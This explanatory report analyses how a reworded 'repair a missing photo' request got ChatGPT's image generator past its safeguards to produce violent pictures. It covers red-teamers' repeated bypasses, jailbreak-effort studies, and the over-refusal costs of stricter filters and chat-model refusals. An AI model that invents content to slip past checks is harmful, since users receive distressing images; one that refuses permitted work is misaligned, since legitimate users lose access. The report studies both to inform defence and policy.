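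A fixed set of prompts is good for comparing two models, but it can also miss the kinds of requests people invent later. The joke about a missing photo became popular only after OpenAI had published the April results. A request that left the subject open would not have affected the score unless OpenAI had included something similar.

The biggest gap is the lack of a figure for everyday use. OpenAI stresses that its hostile prompts don't represent normal traffic, so the 0.87% rate shouldn't be applied to everything people make. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the total at 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and the service for outside developers. To take an invented rate, if one in every million of those images broke the rules and got past the checks, people would receive 4,000 such images a week.

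OpenAI may be able to publish something closer to the real rate. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a different classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The card has one section on tests with prepared data and another on "online evaluation", which normally means testing on live traffic. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no online evaluation section. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called the release rare in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers. Violence would be harder to measure this way, because the rules allow some of it and two reviewers could disagree about the same picture. But even an approximate rate with a stated margin of error would be more useful for judging the June finding than another result on hostile prompts.

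### Outside tests of image classifiers

Researchers outside OpenAI can't run its image check separately from the rest of ChatGPT. They have tested other classifiers, with results that vary widely.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a paper from March 2026, compared three safety checks with human judgement. Two people independently labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched the final labels 59.0% of the time, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and Moderation API, probably OpenAI's service of that name, 89.2%.

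Moderation API disagreed with people on about 43 of the 400 pictures, but that figure doesn't show how many unsafe pictures it missed, because some or all of the 43 could be safe pictures that it flagged. The two labellers also disagreed with each other on some pictures. Their Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of a classifier's apparent errors are therefore pictures about which reasonable people differ.

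*Going PLACES* (2026) found a much higher miss rate with a different kind of image. Participants in the Global South wrote prompts and submitted the results they considered harmful. Google's image classifier, ShieldGemma 2, rated 55.5% of these images as safe. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it would miss images that were harmful in other ways, and the figure overstates how often it fails at its intended job. It detected violent or graphic images most easily and sexually explicit ones least easily. OpenAI's September figures suggest the reverse for its own checks, so violence isn't necessarily harder than sexual content for every classifier to detect.

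A fair comparison needs to measure both missed images and false alarms, since a detector that flagged everything would miss nothing. *FVH-Bench* (2026) makes this possible by testing each detector on 500 generated images that people have confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same visual types. One detector is GPT-5.4, the chat model named in reports of the June finding, and it receives the image without the prompt. The same method could test how well a model recognises realistic crime scenes, with film stills and news photographs as the harmless examples.

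Other companies' image generators have trouble with violence too. *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time on the T2ISafety benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. These rates can't be used to rank either product against ChatGPT, because OpenAI used different prompts and grading. According to the report, Nano Banana Pro tends to alter risky prompts to produce milder pictures. Seedream either blocks a request or lets it through, and the resulting images are often very unpleasant. By that description, ChatGPT's thinking mode is somewhat like Nano Banana Pro, while its instant mode relies more on blocking.

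### The cost of stricter checks

OpenAI could miss fewer violent images by blocking more requests, but it would also refuse more pictures that its rules allow. The company measured this tradeoff in March 2025 for GPT-4o's image generator. It compared the system using only its prompt and image checks with the same system when the chat model could also refuse requests. For both setups, OpenAI reported how often the system avoided producing a forbidden picture and how often it correctly accepted an allowed request.

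| Source of the prompts | Safe results, without and with chat-model refusals | Allowed requests accepted, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers, all subjects | 95.5%, 97.1% | 94.1%, 85.6% |
| Automated red-teaming, all subjects | 96.9%, 97.5% | 89.9%, 83.0% |
| Human red-teamers, violent, abusive or hateful images | 91.4%, 95.2% | 91.7%, 79.5% |
| Automated red-teaming, violent, abusive or hateful images | 95.9%, 96.8% | 88.9%, 82.1% |
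| Realistic scenarios | 92.9%, 93.2% | 99.6%, 99.3% |

On the human red-teamers' prompts, the refusals raised the safe share by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the acceptance rate for allowed requests by 8.5 points. If a product received equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests of this kind, it would refuse about five allowed requests for each forbidden picture it prevented. For violent, abusive or hateful images, the ratio was about three to one, but the system refused one allowed request in five.

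People and programs wrote these prompts to find failures in the checks, so even the allowed ones probably resembled forbidden ones. On prompts that reflected realistic use, over-refusal almost disappeared. The refusals lowered acceptance by only 0.3 points, but they also raised safety by only 0.3 points. Someone asking for an ordinary picture would hardly have noticed them, but a crime novelist or a nurse might have met them often.

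About 7% of OpenAI's results for realistic scenarios were unsafe, the closest figure it has published to an everyday miss rate for an image generator. OpenAI drew the prompts from its safety categories, so the figure is not the share of all pictures that broke the rules. It also comes from a system more than a year older than the one Mindgard tested.

In the same document, OpenAI said it was being more permissive with borderline cases of violence than it had been with DALL·E. The public can't judge that choice without knowing how often the checks miss violent images and how often they wrongly refuse allowed requests. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report only results on hostile prompts, so they don't show the rate of wrongful refusals. The 96.1% recall in April could have come from better checks, stricter ones, or both.

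In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that even at its low moderation setting, OpenAI's API for outside software rejected Images 2.0 requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. The developer had asked for six pictures and received an error message instead. This could be over-refusal, but one person's rejected requests can't show how often it happens. If the developer was right about the difference, results from one product may not apply to the other.

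### Why the image check may have passed the June pictures

The June pictures may have been ordinary misses, within the image check's known error rate. At the April rate in instant mode, the check misses about one violating image in eight. If Mindgard's prompts produced 40 violating images, about five would reach the user, roughly as many as the press described.

OpenAI may also have set the check to allow such pictures. Its 2025 policy for image generation aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent pictures only "in certain contexts". If OpenAI designed the check to allow pictures that might be for art or film, the check could have approved a picture of a wounded woman without malfunctioning. OpenAI says that the check examines the final image, but does not say whether it also considers the prompt. If it did, a harmless-looking prompt would have made approval more likely.

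Another possibility is that the checks miss a particular kind of violent image. The picture of a bound and gagged woman apparently showed fear and restraint rather than blood. A check trained mainly on weapons and open wounds might consistently miss such images, and a test made up of explicit requests for violence might not reveal the problem.

A software fault may also have stopped the check from running on some pictures, or ChatGPT may still have been using Images 1.5, whose checks could have had a different miss rate. OpenAI has not said which of these explanations apply.

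Knowing how many pictures the image check blocked during Mindgard's sessions would narrow down the possible explanations. If it blocked about seven violent pictures for each one it let through, the June examples were ordinary misses. If it blocked almost none, OpenAI needed to look for a blind spot, a permissive setting or a malfunction.

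## Does blocking a prompt solve the problem?

Blocking a prompt stops people who copy it but often fails against someone willing to reword it, so it is a reasonable emergency measure but a poor permanent fix. OpenAI could also train ChatGPT to say when a photo is missing, strengthen the image check, or try to make the image model unable to draw such scenes. The company has not said whether it did any of these in June.

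### Blocking a type of prompt

A block can be a list of forbidden wordings or a classifier trained on examples of forbidden requests. A list is almost useless against rewording. If ten words in a request could each take three forms, the request would have 3^10 = 59,049 versions, and the list would have to include them all. A classifier learns what its examples have in common, so it can recognise versions it wasn't trained on, but it will miss those that differ too much from the examples.

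Even a narrow block is useful against a joke that spreads on social media. Most people who try it paste the prompt or change it slightly, and they presumably give up if ChatGPT declines. OpenAI can also add a block without retraining the image model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits recent progress in safeguards partly to companies finding and quickly fixing jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request.

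A broader block catches more versions of the prompt but also stops more harmless requests, because the classifier has to react to features they share. For example, many people ask ChatGPT to restore a photo they have attached. OpenAI could avoid blocking most of them by applying the block only when nothing is attached.

Google may have made its filters too broad in August 2026. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), users complained that the Gemini app refused harmless creative writing after an update. One said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. New reviews after the update lowered the app's Play Store score from 4.66 stars to 3.86. This is weak evidence of how often Gemini refused, because the site exists to document AI's downsides and ratings can fall for other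 reasons. The site also cites a red-team report that the filters still missed explicit pictures, but that report is dated 9 August, more than two weeks before the update.

### Noticing that the photo is missing

The reworded request worked only because ChatGPT invented a photo when none was attached. If ChatGPT had replied that the photo was missing, it would have sent no instruction to the image model, and the hint in the wording would have had no effect. Making ChatGPT reply this way would therefore stop every version of the request that asks for changes to a missing photo, including versions nobody has written yet. It would also prevent the merely grotesque pictures that the original joke produced.

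ChatGPT already gave the right answer some of the time. Android Authority's writer received it repeatedly before a variant of the joke produced pictures, so OpenAI would have to make an existing behaviour reliable rather than teach a new one. Ordinary software could help by checking whether the user has attached a file, but recognising that a request depends on a file is harder. The photo may also be further up the conversation, or ChatGPT may have made it earlier. If ChatGPT were too cautious, it would sometimes ask for a picture it already had, which is annoying but only requires the user to send one more message.

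The repair would not help with open-ended requests that don't involve a photo, but it would be useful to other companies. Gemini also invented pictures when Android Authority's writer attached nothing, and Axios reported that the reworded request worked on Grok.

### Strengthening the image check

A better image check would help however the user phrased the request. It would also address the existing check's failure in June.

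The drawback of a stricter check is that it would also withhold some harmless images. In the earlier invented example, 4,000 violating images get through each week, out of 4 billion. If a stricter check stopped half of the violating images but wrongly withheld one harmless image in a thousand, OpenAI would stop 2,000 violating images a week and withhold about 4 million harmless ones, or 2,000 for every violating image stopped. Violating images are so rare in this example that the check would have to withhold fewer than one harmless image in two million for its correct refusals to outnumber its wrong ones.

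OpenAI could block fewer legitimate pictures by comparing each picture with the request. A nurse who asks for a picture of a head wound expects to see one, but someone who asks for a repaired family photo doesn't. If the image check were strict only when the user hadn't asked for violence, it could block pictures like Mindgard's and still allow the nurse's. An attacker would also have more trouble getting past both checks, because naming the violence could trigger the prompt check, and leaving it out would make the image check stricter.

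Such a comparison would introduce errors of its own. For example, a request for the last scene of *Hamlet* doesn't mention corpses, but a faithful picture would contain several. OpenAI says it trained the monitor for Images 2.5 to reason about a prompt's intent, which may be a step in this direction.

### Removing the ability

In its July post, Mindgard points out that guardrails reduce risk but "do not remove the underlying capabilities". OpenAI could try to remove those capabilities by leaving violent pictures out of the training data or by altering the finished model. Complete removal would make the wording of a request irrelevant, but it is hard to achieve. The retraining experiments showed that a model trained without pictures flagged as unsafe can still combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures.

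Altering the finished model can work well, at least for nudity. *AEGIS* (2026) compares many safety methods for Stable Diffusion and counts the exposed body parts in pictures made from hostile prompts. The table shows some of the results, and its right-hand column leaves out bellies, feet and armpits, which make up more than half of the unaltered model's total.

| Version of the model | All exposed body parts | Genitals, breasts and buttocks |
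|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unaltered | 252 | 122 |
| FMN | 233 | 113 |
| ESD-u | 139 | 67 |
| UCE | 51 | 25 |
| ConceptPrune | 15 | 4 |
| AEGIS | 5 | 4 |

FMN hardly helped, while ConceptPrune and AEGIS removed almost everything, though neither reached zero. ConceptPrune and AEGIS tied on the more explicit body parts, and AEGIS did three times as well on the full count only because it did better on bellies, feet and armpits.

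Gore may be harder to remove than nudity if it is easier to assemble from harmless parts. DICE, for instance, reduced the number of violent pictures but left many.

Successfully removing a model's ability to draw wounds would also make it of little use to nurses, war historians and horror film directors, whom OpenAI's rules may allow to have such images. A less drastic aim is to keep the ability but weaken the tendency, so that the model draws gore only for people who ask for it. This seems closer to what Mindgard wants, since it complained that OpenAI's June fix had not addressed the model's "underlying tendency".

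The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of training can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but it says it is still unclear how targeted and effective this can be. The institute discusses the method for open-weight models, which people can download and run with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI runs ChatGPT's image model on its own systems and controls the checks around it, so it has less need for such a blunt method.

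### Whether OpenAI's fixes held

Mindgard has said that OpenAI's fixes did not stop it. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) summarises the earlier case, which involved sexualised pictures of invented and real people. In June, according to IBTimes UK, the researchers said they could still get round OpenAI's fix for those pictures. In July, Mindgard said it could also get round the additional safeguards against the reworded request.

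This record shows that the fixes were incomplete, but not that they were useless. It comes from a single firm of specialists who were trying to defeat the fixes, and it includes no success rates. The July post also doesn't report whether people who pasted the original joke still got disturbing pictures, which matters more to most users. The audit came before Images 2.5 and 2.6, so it can't show whether the reworded request works on either.

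In October, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, for the Swiss news site Watson, that researchers had got past both OpenAI's and Google's nudity filters. Newer models were reportedly even more vulnerable to producing forbidden nude images. OpenAI's inconclusive September comparison of Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 is consistent with a lack of progress but doesn't show a decline.

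A newer model can be more vulnerable even if it is better at everything else. For example, a capable model may decode a disguised request that a weaker monitor misses. The AI Security Institute compared language models' general ability with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship. Ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort companies put into their defences.

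### How much longer a jailbreak takes

The institute's best-known result is that it has found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it has tested. The answers obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

But safeguards now take longer to defeat in some cases. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the later system's. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

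The expert found and used an already public weakness in the earlier system, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. So part of the gain may have come from fixing known weaknesses, which is what blocking a prompt is supposed to do.

This progress may not extend to violent pictures. The institute tested language models, and biological misuse is among the areas that companies defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, its researcher Xander Davies (2025) compared five hours of jailbreaking work for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also notes that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend. Gore has many harmless uses, several of which OpenAI's rules allow, so it is probably one of the harder subjects to defend.

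The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also got discouraging results when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, reports that all four produced workable information for planning attacks, two with explosives and two on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded every time, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but investigators got round them with common techniques.

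In GAO's test, common techniques still defeated the safeguards of four leading products after years of repairs, even on a subject as serious as mass murder. GAO says the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. The test can't rank the platforms, because GAO gave each one only one of the two subjects and doesn't identify them in its results. It also can't show a trend, because GAO has no earlier test to compare it with.

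### Is rising effort a success?

IBTimes UK reported that Rumman Chowdhury called the companies' task "mountainous" and said that better protections often lead to new ways of evading them. TechCentral.ie described the researchers as stuck in a "cat-and-mouse game". Mindgard succeeded again after each of OpenAI's fixes, and the institute has beaten every system, which supports this reading.

On a more hopeful reading, safeguards succeed when they make abuse slower and harder, even if experts can still get past them. Most users never try to defeat a safeguard, and many who do will lose interest quickly. The institute similarly argues that strong defences on the best models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before dangerous skills become cheap and widely available.

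Making safeguards harder to bypass only helps if successful prompts don't spread. Suppose 10,000 people want a forbidden picture and 100 of them would work for seven hours to get it. Raising the effort from ten minutes to seven hours could cut the number who succeed from 10,000 to 100. But if one of the 100 posts the prompt online, the other 9,900 can copy it in a minute. OpenAI then needs to block that prompt quickly, even if imperfectly, so that the others have to do the work themselves.

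How much a few successful bypasses matter depends on the harm. A single one could be catastrophic if it helped someone build a biological weapon, but someone who spends all day getting an invented murder scene has gained little that a search engine wouldn't have provided. The hopeful reading is therefore largely right for gore. It is less reassuring for nude images of real people, because a stalker may be willing to spend a day on one victim, and deterring thousands of other people doesn't help that victim.

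Neither reading applies to people who tried the joke for fun. They weren't attacking anything, so making attacks harder protects them only by accident. They need ordinary and silly requests to produce harmless results, and OpenAI can measure its progress on that even if Mindgard can still get around its safeguards.

### Whether jailbreaks can be eliminated

Some people conclude from this record that the problem is unfixable in principle. In a separate publication, GAO reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. GAO explains that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones, and that attackers can disguise their requests in many creative ways.

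This judgement is well informed but not proven. "Cannot easily" leaves room for improvement, and a long run of broken systems doesn't establish that every future system will break. Still, the evidence makes it unwise to plan on a perfect safeguard. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, and none has resisted its jailbreaks so far.

The claim that no system can be secure makes most sense if it means that no system can be both widely useful and free of failures. For gore, that is very likely true, because even careful people disagree about which pictures are extreme and which count as art, and OpenAI can't eliminate errors where people don't agree on the right answer. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since ChatGPT could never show anyone a violent picture if OpenAI switched off image generation.

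The fault in June was much narrower. A person who asks ChatGPT to repair a photo but attaches none should not receive a picture of a bound and gagged woman, whatever the limits of art should be. OpenAI can make ChatGPT check for the attachment, even if it can never stop every jailbreak.

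## Who can make a company fix such a fault?

Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have forced it to fix the fault behind the June pictures. Mindgard could report the fault and journalists could ask about it, but the main British, European and American laws on harmful images deal with sexual content, children and real people, so the company's own rules largely govern realistic pictures of invented murder victims.

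### Mindgard's three reports

Mindgard reported three such faults in the first half of 2026. All the dates below come from Mindgard, directly or through the press.

| | Nude images in ChatGPT | Violent images in ChatGPT | Violent and sexual images in Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 1 January | Early May | 11 June |
| Reported | 28 January | May | 12 June |
| First reply | Not stated | Automated | Automated, same day |
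| Published | 19 February | June | 14 July |
| Company's account | OpenAI said it had fixed the fault | OpenAI said it had added safeguards | None |

Mindgard waited 27 days before telling OpenAI about the nude images, then published 22 days later. It gave SpaceXAI 32 days. The companies therefore did not cause all of the delay, although a tester who gets an automated reply has little reason to keep waiting.

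Publicity seems to have helped with the violent pictures. OpenAI announced its new safeguards only after the BBC asked questions, though the company may already have tried to block the prompt. With Grok, publicity did less, since SpaceXAI didn't answer Axios.

The British government put little visible pressure on OpenAI in June. According to IBTimes UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said safeguards were improving but needed more work, and the AI Security Institute would keep helping developers strengthen them before release.

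### Why the routine for software flaws fits badly

Researchers and companies handle flaws in ordinary software through a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately and withholds the details for a limited time while the company reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. If the two sides can't agree, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, an American centre that has handled such reports since 1988. CERT/CC normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not the company has acted.

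OpenAI handles its own security flaws this way. The security company Check Point found that one malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak a user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings afterwards (The Hacker News, 2026). A US government testing centre also found two flaws that could let an attacker impersonate a user of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

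The severity of a violent picture is harder to rate than that of a software flaw. Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, but they have no agreed scale for gore. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, and that companies that boast of robust models have a motive to grade jailbreaks low. Anthropic and several partners have published a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but it would not help anyone decide how bad a picture of a bound woman is.

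There may also be no single patch. OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first bounty programme in 2023 because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to the rules quoted by TechTarget. Google gives a similar reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI's own record partly supports them. Burges Salmon reports that the AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities while testing the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcement and classifiers. But OpenAI had invited those testers and given them access that an outsider like Mindgard doesn't have.

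Chat models' output also varies from run to run, so a company may fail to reproduce a real fault. If a request produces a violent picture once in 20 attempts on average, an employee would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Someone who tried it five times would probably see nothing and close the report. Testers can help by stating how many attempts they made.

### What OpenAI will accept

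OpenAI runs several reporting programmes, and the June finding fits none of them well. Its security programme covers technical flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and sends them to "dedicated channels", for which it sets no deadline.

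In March 2026 the company added a bounty for reporting safety problems, mostly ones involving AI agents that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from this programme too, along with general ways round its content rules that have no demonstrated safety impact. An attack that uses text to hijack someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

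OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. Mindgard could have argued that the violent pictures qualified, because they could distress someone who had only tried a joke, and because OpenAI could make ChatGPT ask for the missing photo. OpenAI could have replied that the harm was slight. Its examples of what it won't reward include information "easily findable via search engines", which is close to the critics' point about searching Google for gore.

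OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in areas it considers dangerous enough. In July it turned a temporary bounty for biological misuse into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. An independent tester who wants to warn the public may reasonably refuse to sign.

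These exclusions are common. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time and harmful or unsafe outputs 45% of the time, compared with 90% for attempts to copy a model. Yet most of the recorded AI incidents in the study involved content safety, which the policies were less likely to cover.

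SpaceXAI directs reports about its models' behaviour to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Mindgard wrote about gore eight months later and also received only an automated response. Since even the chemical weapon report got no human reply, we can infer little from the lack of one to Mindgard.

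### Protection for outside testers

Reporting a fault may also be risky for the tester. OpenAI's usage policies forbid unsolicited safety testing, so a tester who reports a fault can be admitting to breaking them. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who follow their disclosure rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, but only 18% of those that didn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a safe harbour may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the policy excludes jailbreaks.

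In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute proposed extending the disclosure routine for software flaws to AI safeguards. Under the voluntary proposals, companies would run programmes for people to report ways round a safeguard, and in some cases would pay them. Professional Security reports that the two bodies based their principles for such programmes partly on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had just launched could be useful.

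Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further by having companies publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let testers describe their work once a fix is out or a set period has passed. They also want an independent clearinghouse, set up later, to grade each report, alert every affected company and publish how long fixes took. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for their developers, so he has experience of the problem and a stake in how it is solved. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's existing process.

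A clearinghouse would have been useful to Mindgard because its request worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. The clearinghouse could have alerted both companies at once and checked their fixes. But its designers have weapons and cyberattacks in mind, and Mindgard's pictures might have ranked near the bottom of a common severity scale.

Even for testers, possessing some images is legally risky. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told PBS that the law has no exception for research or testing that involves illegal imagery. Pfefferkorn said this leaves developers working "with one hand tied behind their backs", while malicious users ignore the law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. This would help approved organisations,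 but an independent researcher who found an illegal image by accident would still have to rely on the ordinary legal defences.

### What British law covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect children from realistic depictions of serious violence or injury, and "realistic" is broad enough to include generated pictures. A service that children are likely to use may therefore have to keep such pictures from them, but the Act does not ban graphic violence for adults.

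The Act also fits chatbots awkwardly because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act can apply to a chatbot that lets users share what they make or that searches several websites. A picture that ChatGPT invents and shows to one person is neither another user's post nor an ordinary search result. In July 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, held a discussion that covered whether the Act was equipped for chatbots at all, according to its *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would still not cover a non-sexual fake murder scene, which is not illegal in itself.

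Some of the sexual pictures raise a different question. Under the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, possessing an extreme pornographic image is an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The image must meet all of these conditions:

- It appears to have been made solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
- It is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene.
- It explicitly and realistically shows one of several listed acts, including rape, acts that threaten a person's life and sex with a corpse.
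- A reasonable person would think that the people in it were real.

The law covers images "produced by any means", so an AI-generated picture of an invented person can qualify. A picture of a bloodied woman that looks like police evidence probably fails the first condition, even if it hints at sexual violence. An explicit picture of a rape is more likely to meet that condition.

This offence could apply to a red-teamer who saves such a picture as evidence. The Act gives a defence to people with a legitimate reason for possessing the image, and showing a company its fault seems a good one, but the defendant must prove it. The Act also protects people who received an image without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. It is less clear how that applies to a ChatGPT user who asked for a picture, but not that one. The practical advice for both red-teamers and users is to keep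 as little as possible.

### European and American law

The European Union's newest rule bans "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person appear naked, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. According to the National Law Review, it comes from an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July. Mindgard's February finding that ChatGPT put public figures' faces on nude bodies is close to what the ban addresses, but the June pictures of invented victims are not.

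In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act concerns publication, so it hardly applies to a picture that ChatGPT shows only to the person who typed the prompt, and if the victim is invented, there is no one to request removal.

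The table shows how these laws treat pictures of adults.

| | Invented person, murdered, not sexual | Invented person, explicit sexual violence | Real person, undressed without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Legal for adults, but some services must protect children | Possession can be a crime | Creating or sharing it can be a crime |
| EU nudification ban | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
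| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | Not covered | Publishing it can be a crime |

Other laws could still apply if someone used a fake murder scene to harass, defraud or threaten people. Those laws punish the user for misusing the picture, and they don't clearly define what OpenAI may let ChatGPT produce.

### What regulators did about Grok

Governments acted much faster when the pictures showed real people. Around the new year of 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photos of women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Grok posted the results publicly on X.

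Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026). Ofcom and the European Commission also opened investigations into X that month. Australia's online safety regulator asked X to explain its safeguards, as ICMEC Australia's *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI* describes. The non-profit AI Forensics passed material to French regulators. The Commission posed the strongest financial threat, a possible fine of 6% of X's annual revenue, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

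X partly gave in to its critics. After weeks of mostly ignoring or mocking them, it said it would stop users from tagging Grok to make sexually explicit public images of real people, NPR reported. Elon Musk challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and several quickly did.

It was hard to tell from outside how much had changed. In the two rounds of Reuters tests described earlier, Grok produced sexualised pictures less often the second time. Reuters couldn't say whether the model, the policy or chance was responsible, and a difference of that size could well be chance (p ≈ 0.10). ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every one of the same or nearly identical prompts, so OpenAI's safeguards did better than Grok's on that kind of request.

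Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months after xAI's pledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. By then, SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, an AI-generated summary of the company's stock market filing.

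Regulators had advantages in this case that they would lack against the June pictures. Identifiable victims could complain, the images were public, and some of them showed children. British and European law also already regulated X as a social network. Even so, the company only partly backed down under pressure and did not reliably fix the fault.

### Whether the law should require a fix

The best argument for a legal duty is that OpenAI now decides whether a report deserves a human reply, how serious the fault is, when to act and whether to tell anyone what it did. Press coverage can briefly change the company's priorities, but journalists can't inspect its logs or require it to repeat a test, and most faults will never make the news. A company's policy may also change. According to Malwarebytes, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that some companies' safety frameworks allow them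 to weaken safeguards to match competitors, which could lead several companies to relax theirs in turn.

Opponents can point out that a law against "extreme" gore would have to define it, and OpenAI's own rules don't. Companies facing fines would probably refuse requests from the nurse and the war historian to be safe. Such a law might not survive in court in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, declining to treat violence like obscenity, which the Constitution doesn't protect. The evidence of harm from a single generated picture is modest and wouldn't make the law easier to defend.

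An absolute duty would also be impossible to meet. At 4 billion images a week, OpenAI would break the law about four times a week even if its safeguards let through only one violating image per billion.

A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. The law could require large AI companies to answer credible reports within a fixed time, keep records of what they changed, and show a regulator that the repair worked by reporting how often the fault occurred before and after it. The law could also protect testers who report in good faith and handle the images carefully. OpenAI could still decide which pictures of wounds to allow.

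Even this might backfire if a company's records could be used against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the documents could help people sue them for negligence. A company with that worry has a reason not to answer the email. Lawmakers could reduce the worry by limiting how courts may use the reports, as long as the limits don't protect a company that knew of a serious fault and did nothing about it.

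The case for the narrower duty is stronger than the case for a ban on violent pictures. The duty would have required OpenAI to send Mindgard an answer from a person in May and to back its June announcement of "additional safeguards" with figures. Mindgard would have had to supply its own counts too.
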